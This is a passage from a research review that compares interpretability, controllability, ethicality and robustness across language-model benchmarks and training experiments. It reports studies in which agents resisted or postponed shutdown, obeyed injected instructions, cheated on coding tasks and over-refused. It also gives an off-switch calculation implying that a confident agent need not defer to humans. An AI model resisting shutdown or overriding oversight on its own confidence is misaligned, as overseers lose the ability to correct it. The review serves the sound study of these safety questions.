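The evidence that people understand these classifiers better is weaker. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that such claims rest mostly on looking at pictures of what the networks have learned. Srinivas and colleagues did measure the gradients, but they used a program to compare them with those of an image generator. A gradient that looks like a dog may not help anyone predict when the classifier will mistake a wolf for a dog.

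### Whether robust classifiers have clearer units

The human experiment included a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and a robust version of it. When the examples were generated images, people understood the robust version's units significantly better than the standard version's, and the robust version scored higher than every other model except GoogLeNet. With photographs, most of the differences between the nine models were not significant. In the automated ranking of 835 models, which also uses photographs, the robust version ranks below the standard one.

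The generated images may explain the difference. The researchers make them by following a unit's gradient, changing the pixels to activate the unit more strongly. If robust training makes gradients more meaningful, it will also make these images clearer, even if the units are no easier to understand. The improvement would then come from the explanation tool. One pair of models isn't enough to confirm this, but the comparison shows that the choice of tool can determine whether robustness and interpretability seem related.

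*Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports some contrary evidence. In ordinary networks, far fewer units matched a recognisable concept on adversarial images than on normal ones, whereas units in adversarially trained networks were more consistent. However, a unit that responds the same way to normal and altered images is by definition robust. The test therefore partly measures robustness itself, so some correlation between its results and robustness is inevitable.

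All of this evidence concerns image classifiers. None of these studies correlates language models' resistance to jailbreaks or injected instructions with any interpretability score.

### Controllability and ethicality

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) comes closest to reporting a correlation between interpretability and controllability. It measures how well 12 language models follow eight instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as numbering the sentences, writing in Spanish or avoiding a certain word. The paper calls this controllability, but it is much narrower than the property in Ji and colleagues' survey, since a model could number every sentence when told to and still resist being shut down.

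Even this narrow ability seems to have at least two parts. The six tasks that involve adding something or changing the style correlated with one another at 0.61 on average, and the two that involve leaving something out correlated at 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29.

Van Deventer and colleagues then correlated scores on each of the eight tasks with scores on six monitorability tests. One test measures whether a model's reasoning reveals which physics theorems it used. On that test, all six adding and style tasks correlated positively with monitorability (0.29 to 0.74), while avoiding a word (−0.55) and avoiding the first person (−0.37) correlated negatively. All eight tasks correlated positively with monitorability on a test with misleading suggestions about moral questions. On two other tests, most correlations were weak.

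These results are too uncertain to show how the two properties are related. With only 12 models, a correlation of −0.55 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to just above zero. Among 48 correlations, a few will also be large by chance. On three of the six tests, most models scored near the top or bottom of the scale, so small errors could change their ranking. Van Deventer and colleagues treat the correlations as descriptive.

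Interpretability scores seem to have no correlation with ethicality. Some interpretability tests use moral questions, but they don't score whether the model behaves well. In one of Mayne and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The test counts this against the explanation, because it misled the predictors about what the model would do, but doesn't score the choice itself. A model that openly said it preferred to save women would do better on this test without being any less biased.

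No one has published the scores needed to test whether interpretable models tend to be more ethical or more likely to accept human oversight, so the empty cells are not evidence that interpretability is a separate property.

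## How controllability relates to ethical behaviour and to robustness

Researchers use "controllability" to mean at least four things: following instructions, giving priority to the right person's instructions, adopting a requested style or set of values, and accepting correction and shutdown. The last is closest to Ji and colleagues' definition. Whether controllability correlates with ethicality or robustness depends partly on which of these a test measures.

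### Four meanings of controllability

In the simplest sense, a model is controllable if it does what it is told. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 365 tests with no conflicting instructions. The configurations averaged 96.6 percent on tests with developer rules and 98.3 percent on tasks that used tools. Averages this close to the maximum leave little variation in the scores to correlate with anything else.

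The other 2,323 tests in IH-Benchmark set one instruction against another to find out which one models follow. In some, the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, forbids the word "example", and the user then asks for a couple of examples. On average, models followed the system prompt 84.6 percent of the time. In other tests, a tool returns text that contains an instruction, and models resisted it 69.6 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all of these instructions, while Qwen 3 235B resisted only 5.4 percent.

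LLM judges can be bad at scoring answers when the user's request conflicts with the system prompt. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judges tend to prefer the answer that obeys the user, and that most did worse than random guessing on these cases. McCauley and colleagues score more than half of their tests with programs alone, and their LLM judges agreed with people on all 300 answers checked.

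A steerable model shifts its answers toward a style or set of values a user requests. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) measures how far models' answers shift when a prompt tells them to value or reject something, and found the largest shifts in Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering works less well as the requested behaviour becomes more specific.

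A large shift isn't necessarily an accurate one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing a model's distance from the target before and after steering:

gain = D(default, target) − D(steered, target)

Here D measures the difference between two sets of answers. Suppose a model normally agrees with a statement 50 percent of the time, and a user asks it to answer like a group in which 70 percent agree. If it then agrees 90 percent of the time, it has moved 40 points but is still 20 points from the target, so the gain is zero. Steering can also change things the user didn't ask to change. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025), which tested requests about qualities of a text such as its reading difficulty and formality, found severe side effects in every model.

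*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents accept shutdown by inserting requests to stop into recordings of agents working on software tasks. The agents could use a tool to check whether a request came from their trusted operator. In 63,000 trials with seven models, agents disobeyed 0.8 percent of requests on one benchmark, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2. Some agents carried on even after the tool had confirmed the request. Kimi K3, for instance, postponed one shutdown because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. The test can't detect an agent that persuades its operator never to request a shutdown.

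An earlier experiment found much more resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to. Unclear instructions may explain part of this. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar setting and found that the model's resistance vanished when the prompt said that accepting shutdown took priority over the task.

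### Whether the four go together

No study above scores the same models on all four properties. Some evidence suggests that tests of the same kind agree. In IH-Benchmark, upholding the system prompt against a user correlates at 0.83 with upholding the user's request against a tool. In Biyani and colleagues' data, models' ranks for accepting shutdown on the two benchmarks correlate at 0.81, but the correlation fell to 0.32 when the researchers removed the checking tool and its instructions. Both shutdown correlations are very uncertain because they come from only seven models.

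There is less evidence across the four meanings. The system prompt is supposed to outrank the user, so a model that respects this priority should allow shutdown more often when the instruction to do so is in the system prompt. But Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed the instruction less often there than in the user's message, so accepting shutdown may not be a case of respecting priority.

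### The argument that controllability and ethicality conflict

A model can't be both completely obedient and completely ethical. If it obeys every instruction, it will help with fraud when a user asks. But if it always acts on its own ethics, it will refuse to stop whenever it judges that carrying on would do more good. *The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, that a model which pushes back against bad instructions may also be impossible to correct.

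Measuring steerability brings controllability into conflict with ethical behaviour. The most steerable models in *VALUEFLOW* also moved far toward rejecting benevolence when prompted to. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B's support for limiting people's rights changed greatly with the persona in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted such changes in English but not in other languages. A tester could count that resistance as ethical firmness or as a lack of controllability.

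Controllability and ethical behaviour can also conflict when everyone means well. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two theoretical results. In the "off-switch game", an agent that is unsure of its true objective has a reason to leave its off switch working, because a human's decision to use the switch is evidence that continuing would be bad. But if the human makes mistakes, an agent that acts on its own estimate of what the human wants can achieve more than one that obeys.

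A calculation shows when each result applies. Suppose an agent assigns probability p to its plan being good, worth +1, and probability 1 − p to its being bad, worth −1. A human who can block the plan misjudges it with probability e.

value of acting alone = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of letting the human decide = p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e

Letting the human decide is better only if the human is wrong less often than the agent expects to be (e < 1 − p). If the human errs 30 percent of the time, an agent that is 60 percent sure of its plan should defer, but one that is 95 percent sure should not. However, the agent may be confident and wrong, and it would then see no ethical reason to accept correction when it most needs it.

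Some researchers would therefore put corrigibility first. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) even treats ethics-based reasoning as a distraction in training a model to be corrigible.

### Refusing harm and still accepting shutdown

One reply is that accepting shutdown doesn't have to depend on the agent's ethical judgement at the time. A model can both refuse harmful tasks and stop when told, because each is a way of not acting. For example, it could refuse to write a phishing email and also stop halfway through a harmless job that it would otherwise finish.

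*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, and a submissive one, which also follows malicious instructions. It calls the design of agents that are corrigible but keep ethical limits an unsolved problem, though there are proposals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, and offers a design that achieves both if humans are moderately vigilant. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for changing a goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. In its experiments, language models given a coding goal changed in this way showed much less incorrigible behaviour.

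Controllability and ethical behaviour can still conflict. Stopping can do harm, for example if an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's patient records. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, since the desirable response to a shutdown request may be different in different situations. Corrigibility also includes accepting changes to one's objectives, so a fully corrigible model would let a malicious owner train away its refusals. These conflicts arise in far fewer situations than the argument from extremes suggests.

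Bühler and colleagues used a 15-turn marshmallow game to test whether current models can be stoppable without being exploitable. In one version, a model could take one marshmallow or wait until the end for two. The user told it to take the one, and it counted as exploitable if it obeyed. In the other version, taking early gave the model one marshmallow for every remaining turn, whereas waiting gave it only three. The user told it to wait, and obeying counted as being stoppable.

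Seven of the 12 models mostly obeyed both the exploitative instruction and the instruction to wait. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 had good results on both, refusing the exploitative instruction in all 20 trials and accepting the instruction to wait in all 20. The last model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, seemed hard to stop only because it mistook the final turn for the end of the game. If we count it as obedient and treat every result as a pass or a fail, being stoppable and being exploitable correlate at 0.63. Models that a user can stop therefore tend to be exploitable, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 show that a model can be stoppable without being exploitable.

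Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every planted instruction in IH-Benchmark but ignored its own user in the marshmallow game. A model can therefore be excellent at ignoring people without authority and still disobey its user, at least in a game. This result doesn't show that the model would behave unethically, because losing a marshmallow is not an ethical harm. The models also may not have taken the game seriously. Claude Opus 4.6 called the instruction to wait a test or a manipulation in 11 of its 20 trials.

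### Why injected instructions test two properties

An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction, as in the earlier example of the email about bank details, fails on both robustness and controllability. Papers on instruction priority support counting this as a controllability failure. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this kind of attack, called prompt injection, as a tool's output overriding the user, and a jailbreak as a user overriding the system's safety instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) treats injection as a special case of priority failure, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) calls the priority order a core mechanism for keeping language models controllable.

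Some injections also test ethicality. In IH-Benchmark, models resisted 80.3 percent of planted instructions to leak information but only 49.8 percent of planted instructions to change the form of an answer, such as its language. Models may ignore the instructions to leak information partly because they look harmful, regardless of their source. However, the models rank in nearly the same order on both kinds, with a rank correlation of 0.90 among the 12 models that McCauley and colleagues report in most detail. They chose those models to cover a wide range of performance, which makes a high correlation more likely.

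Shutdown requests separate robustness from controllability better, because the same words can come from an operator or an attacker. Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files and database results that agents read during their tasks. An agent should ignore these requests but obey genuine ones. The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2. The agents could not check signatures when they read the planted requests.

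| Model | Disobeyed genuine requests, with signature check | Disobeyed genuine requests, without it | Stopped for planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

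Without the signature check, obeying genuine requests and resisting planted ones have a rank correlation of −0.74 across seven models. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.96 to just above zero. A negative correlation still makes sense, because an agent that readily follows requests will obey both kinds and a more cautious one will ignore both, just as a strict model refuses both harmful and harmless prompts.

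The agents responded differently to genuine and planted requests to stop, even though the planted ones used the same words and claimed to come from a human overseer. They obeyed 96.9 percent of the genuine requests and 29 percent of the planted ones.

The signature check greatly reduced disobedience in most models. Fable 5 went from disobeying almost a quarter of genuine requests to disobeying none. The check came with instructions that identified the trusted operator and listed the possible responses, so the tool itself may not account for all of the improvement. But much of the apparent conflict between robustness and controllability seems to come from the agents' uncertainty about who is speaking.

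### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In a larger comparison, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang and colleagues audited four agent-safety benchmarks with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test how models handle injected instructions, and AgentHarm tests how they handle harmful tasks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the comparison depends on the other three benchmarks.

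Among seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge seemed to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks in AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The early result could easily have been chance. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

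R-Judge's main score is also flawed, because a model that called every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. The main score has a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a measure of capability, but the share of harmless records that a model recognises has a correlation of 0.16.

Comparing InjecAgent with AgentHarm is more informative about the four properties because AgentHarm mostly measures ethicality. In the published scores for 18 models, resisting injections and avoiding harmful tasks have a rank correlation of −0.24, with an interval from about −0.64 to 0.26. The main InjecAgent score leaves out outputs that the scorer couldn't interpret. The correlation is −0.06 if these outputs count as successful attacks and −0.20 if they count as safe. None of the three scoring methods shows a tendency for agents that resist injections to also avoid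 harmful tasks.

Incompetence may account for part of the negative correlation. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models, has the best score on it. The same model resisted only 32 percent of injections and gave usable output in 116 of 300 cases. Excluding this model, the correlation is −0.13.

Wang and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with three outside measures: success at customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and safety under three kinds of jailbreak. They removed the effect of capability, measured with MMLU and GPQA (a test of difficult science questions), from the correlations for the three benchmarks.

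| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, harmless records | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

More capable models did better at ordinary tasks. Capability correlated negatively with avoiding blackmail and leaks, but this correlation weakened in a larger panel. Of the nine correlations for the safety benchmarks, only the one between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test (0.72) stands out after adjustment for capability. Resampling by developer gives it an interval from 0.17 to 0.97.

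Both of those tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation of 0.72 is between two measures of the same property. Some of that correlation may arise because both tests use OpenAI models as graders. A general unwillingness to help is a less likely explanation, because models that did well on AgentHarm were no more or less likely than others to answer harmless prompts that look harmful.

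This result is some evidence against treating robustness as a single category. Ji and colleagues count resistance to both jailbreaks and injections as robustness, yet the jailbreak test agrees much better with AgentHarm than with InjecAgent. The correlation between the jailbreak test and InjecAgent is 0.21, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.67, which is too uncertain to prove that the two kinds of resistance are separate. But the pattern fits Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' finding that refusals of plain and disguised harmful requests belong to the same factor. Resisting jailbreaks may be more closely related to refusing harmful requests than to resisting attackers in general.

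### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Li and colleagues, who catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks, also ran a consistency check on 12 newer models. They used AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, the test with performance targets. To measure agreement they used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every benchmark ranks the models in the same order. It is related to the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks:

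average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

where m is the number of benchmarks. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10, which corresponds to an average correlation of −0.20. The p-value was 0.94, so there was no sign of agreement. Taken at face value, this means that an agent's safety on one of these benchmarks gives no indication of its safety on the others.

However, two of the four sets of scores are doubtful. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models resisted every attack, so the benchmark barely distinguishes them. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear to have obeyed every injected instruction, while Grok 4.20 looks safest with an attack success rate of 40 percent. But the first three models resisted every attack on InjecAgent, and on IH-Benchmark Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 100 percent of planted instructions and GPT-5.4 97.2 percent, compared with only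 61.2 percent for Grok 4.20.

Li and colleagues attribute this to highly capable agents following all instructions, including injected ones. The AgentDojo figures may instead be the wrong way round and give the share of attacks that failed, but nobody seems to have checked this. Recalculating W from the rounded scores gives 0.15 to 0.19 for the figures as printed, depending on the treatment of ties, and 0.45 to 0.56 with the AgentDojo figures reversed. With that reversal, the average correlation would be about 0.3 to 0.4. Much of this agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would be the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks.

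A reversal would also change the sign of the strongest correlation between two benchmarks. As printed, agents that resist injections on AgentDojo tend to break more constraints on ODCV-Bench (Kendall's τ = −0.53, not significant after correction for multiple comparisons). With the figures reversed, the correlation would be 0.53, and agents that resist injected instructions would also tend to respect ethical limits.

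## What happens to the other properties when training changes one

The correlations so far mostly come from comparing different models. They can't tell a developer what the developer usually wants to know, such as whether training a model to be more robust will make it less controllable. Scores on two properties may rise together only because a developer that invests heavily in safety has separate teams improving each one. Experiments that change one model and measure several properties give more direct evidence.

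### Correlations between models and within them

The following example uses invented scores. Suppose three developers spend different amounts on safety, so their models start with different scores. Each developer then trains its model to reject instructions more readily. Each model ignores more injected instructions, which raises its robustness score by five points, but it also ignores more genuine ones, which lowers its controllability score by five.

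| Developer | Robustness before | Robustness after | Controllability before | Controllability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 65 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 85 | 80 | 75 |

Across the six versions, robustness and controllability correlate at 0.92. Yet within each developer's pair, every point of robustness costs a point of controllability. The covariance, which is the correlation before standardising, splits into two parts:

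total covariance = covariance between developers + covariance within developers

143.75 = 150 − 6.25

The differences between developers are so large that they hide the effect of the training.

Two properties can also be weakly correlated across models even when changing one would change the other. If every developer keeps training until its model passes the same ethics test, ethicality scores will vary little between models and so correlate weakly with everything else. Changing one model's ethicality might still change its robustness.

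If one training method changes robustness without changing ethicality, that is enough to show that robustness can change separately. But a method that changes both doesn't show that they always change together, because a different method might change only one.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Nature, 2026). As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, for example, that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

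Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for educational purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect comes from the apparent intent behind the code rather than the code itself.

The trained models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they didn't show the same broad misbehaviour. Refusal of harmful requests can therefore change separately from other good behaviour, although both belong to ethicality. This fits Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' finding that refusal strictness is a separate factor. A test of refusals could also miss emergent misalignment completely.

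The effect is less general than it first seemed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They had each model complete 240 sentences on subjects such as deception, power seeking and self-preservation, and compared versions trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both of their training runs. Each has more than 200 billion parameters.

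Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the broader misbehavior to overtraining. In the seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before a significant difference in alignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level by step 8 of 40 in one run. Stopping early would therefore usually produce a model that writes insecure code but doesn't misbehave more broadly, though a difference too small to be significant might remain.

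Overtraining can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned early in training. Stopping before that happened always meant losing more than a tenth of what the model would have learned. Medical advice is closer to the test's questions about harm than code is, which may explain the difference.

Truthfulness and alignment also changed largely independently. Of the 24 runs that trained open models on insecure code, 13 lowered TruthfulQA scores, seven lowered alignment test scores, and five lowered both. If the two effects were unrelated, we would expect about four runs to lower both.

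Later training can partly reverse emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions, models that gave more harmful answers also tended to rate themselves as more harmful (rank correlation 0.79).

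The models therefore became less ethical but could still describe their behaviour with some accuracy, which is one part of interpretability. Their self-ratings were less accurate after retraining. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trivia models' harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. Anyone who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how much the retraining helped.

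### Training for beneficial behaviour

Jagadeesh and colleagues, who had found weak correlations between evaluations of OpenAI's models, tested whether good behaviour spreads too. They generated conversations in 12 domains and rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, corrigibility and openness about uncertainty. These conversations replaced 5 percent of the data in a reinforcement learning run. A comparison model received the same amount of training on only the usual data.

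The trained model scored higher on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 and got significantly worse on three. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked. The gains therefore depended on the rewards and not just on the topics of the conversations.

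The benefits also spread across domains. A model trained for beneficial behaviour only in conversations about health did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, it scored 0.400 for not cheating, while the comparison model scored 0.136.

The main run is especially useful here because the researchers measured something related to each of the four properties.

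| Property | Measure | Comparison model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicality | Fairness | 0.532 | 0.764 |
| Controllability | Corrigibility | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| Robustness | Points lost when a prompt assigns a harmful medical persona (lower is better) | 0.251 | 0.119 |
| Interpretability | Monitorability on a test of scheming | 0.740 | 0.907 |

All four properties improved, but this doesn't show that they are linked. The training directly rewarded fairness, corrigibility and openness about assumptions, so each could have improved independently. The health run doesn't show a link either, because it restricted the subject of the conversations but still rewarded beneficial behaviour in general. A better test would reward corrigibility alone and then measure fairness, but none of the runs did this.

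The robustness result is more informative because resisting harmful personas wasn't one of the 15 traits. Training made the model harder to steer toward harm without making it harder to steer toward good behaviour. When a prompt assigned it a helpful medical persona, it improved about as much as the comparison model.

Some of the gains come from refusals, which rose from 13.2 to 23.9 percent on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday chats. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. However, the gain on the scheming test was only 0.002.

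Training for beneficial traits may also protect against emergent misalignment. After further training on bad medical advice, the score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08 for the model trained for these traits and by 0.36 for a model without any reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning might offer the same protection, since this comparison doesn't test it separately.

### Preference training and reasoning training

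Training on human preferences, which most chat models go through, can improve one part of ethicality while damaging another. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested such training on four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The share of immoral acts that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8 percent to about 39 percent. But their agreement with stereotypes rose from less than 40 percent to more than 80 percent. They also leaked more private information, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by a quarter.

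Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more sycophantic, so that they agreed with whatever statement the user made. The improvement in ethics could have a similar cause. In the ethics test, models had to say whether an act was against human morality. Every act was wrong, so the right answer was always yes. In the stereotype test, yes was always the biased answer. A model that had only learned to say yes more often would therefore seem both more ethical and more prejudiced.

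Training a model to reason step by step also has side effects. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared chat models with reasoning models made from them through reinforcement learning, imitation of written-out reasoning, or distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. The table shows averages for moral questions and for prompts that contain stereotypes.

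| Model | Moral questions answered correctly | Moral questions refused | Stereotyped answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat models | 59.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Imitation | 25.7% | 82.7% | 4.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 15.8% | 14.4% |
| Distillation | 52.5% | 32.0% | 10.5% |

Imitation also lowered robustness, which Kini and colleagues measured as accuracy on questions about recent events. These models refused 73.6 percent of questions about 2023 and answered almost none correctly. Ethicality and robustness both seem to have dropped because the models refused nearly everything.

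Reinforcement learning, by contrast, almost tripled the rate of stereotyped answers but left accuracy on the 2023 questions at about 6 percent. Accuracy that low had little room to fall, so this is weak evidence that ethicality can change without robustness changing.

### Domain adaptation and adversarial data

Companies often train small models on text from their own field. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) measured how truthful three small models were, and how often they failed to refuse harmful requests, after training on healthcare, legal or financial data. One of them, TinyLlama, refused nothing even before this training. The table shows some results for the other two.

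| Model and field | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | Harmful requests not refused before | Harmful requests not refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, healthcare | 0.531 | 0.462 | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-2 2B, legal | 0.531 | 0.523 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, healthcare | 0.434 | 0.408 | 8.5% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, legal | 0.434 | 0.456 | 8.5% | 10.2% |

Training on healthcare data made both models less truthful and less likely to refuse. Training on legal data made Llama slightly more truthful but hardly changed how often it refused. So whether the two scores changed together depended on the model and the field.

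An earlier version of the study reported that legal training had destroyed Llama's refusals, with the model failing to refuse 70.2 percent of harmful requests. The correct figure was 10.2 percent. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "I can't" but didn't recognise curly apostrophes, which the trained model often used. Training can change how a model writes, and a crude scorer may record this as a change in safety. Comparing a model with its earlier version therefore doesn't remove method variance.

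Paramkusham also repeated the training with misleading statements inserted into many of the examples. Compared with training on clean data, this changed TruthfulQA scores by at most 0.01 and refusal rates by at most five percentage points, in no consistent direction. The statements were not designed to defeat the model being trained, as they would be in the usual form of adversarial training. That form has a clearer side effect in image classifiers, where it makes gradients easier to read. None of the language model studies in this section trained a model to resist attacks and then measured its interpretability or controllability.

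### A worked example from pruning

Pruning shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Lin and colleagues pruned three models with two methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, which choose the weights differently. Unstructured pruning can remove weights anywhere. A 4:8 pattern removes four weights from every group of eight, and a 2:4 pattern, the most restrictive, removes two from every four. These are the results for Gemma-1.1-7B, with ranks in brackets.

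| Version | Ethics | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.19 (1) | 68.90 (1) | 44.73 (2) |
| Unstructured, SparseGPT | 81.12 (2) | 63.84 (4) | 38.43 (3) |
| Unstructured, Wanda | 80.90 (3) | 64.41 (3) | 29.82 (6) |
| 4:8, SparseGPT | 77.36 (4) | 65.20 (2) | 32.66 (5) |
| 4:8, Wanda | 74.87 (5) | 63.57 (5) | 54.50 (1) |
| 2:4, SparseGPT | 72.92 (7) | 61.82 (6) | 24.43 (7) |
| 2:4, Wanda | 73.08 (6) | 59.27 (7) | 36.23 (4) |

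The rank correlation depends on the difference d between each version's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Across the seven versions, the rank correlation between ethics and robustness is 0.82 (the squared rank differences add up to 10, which gives 1 − 60/336). The correlation between ethics and fairness is 0.43, with squared rank differences that add up to 32. The same calculation for the other two models gives different results for fairness.

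| Model | Ethics and robustness | Ethics and fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | −0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | −0.36 |

With seven independent versions, a correlation would need to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level. These versions all derive from one model, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

Ethics and robustness probably fell together because pruning made the models less capable. The ethics score includes ETHICS and the robustness score includes AdvGLUE, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on both closely follow capability. Lin and colleagues don't report a capability benchmark that would let us check this.

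In the most damaged version of Llama, the ethics score fell from 81.29 to 59.61, but the fairness score doubled from 36.03 to 72.04. The fairness score partly measures bias in subjective choices, so the damaged model may seem fair only because it no longer expresses consistent preferences.

A model's robustness can fall without its ethics score falling. Unstructured pruning with Wanda lowered Qwen's robustness score from 67.05 to 61.01, while its ethics score rose slightly, from 83.78 to 84.42.

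Comparing the three original models can also be misleading. Qwen has the highest ethics score, followed by Gemma and Llama, but the order is reversed for robustness. The correlation between models is therefore −1, although the correlation among the versions of each model is positive. Three models could easily fall into that order by chance, but anyone who looked only at them would expect a trade-off that pruning doesn't produce.

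### Steering one behaviour at a time

Researchers can also change a model without training it. In activation steering, they add a learned direction to the model's internal activity while it writes, to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, in each of three open models and measured the effect on 67 behaviours (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026). Between a third and a half of the possible side effects were statistically significant.

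Some side effects depended on which behaviour the researchers steered. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 percent of cases. A correlation can't represent this difference because it is the same in both directions.

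One pattern explained about 64 percent of the variance in the side effects. It mainly separates long, elaborate answers from short ones, so it has no obvious link to alignment.

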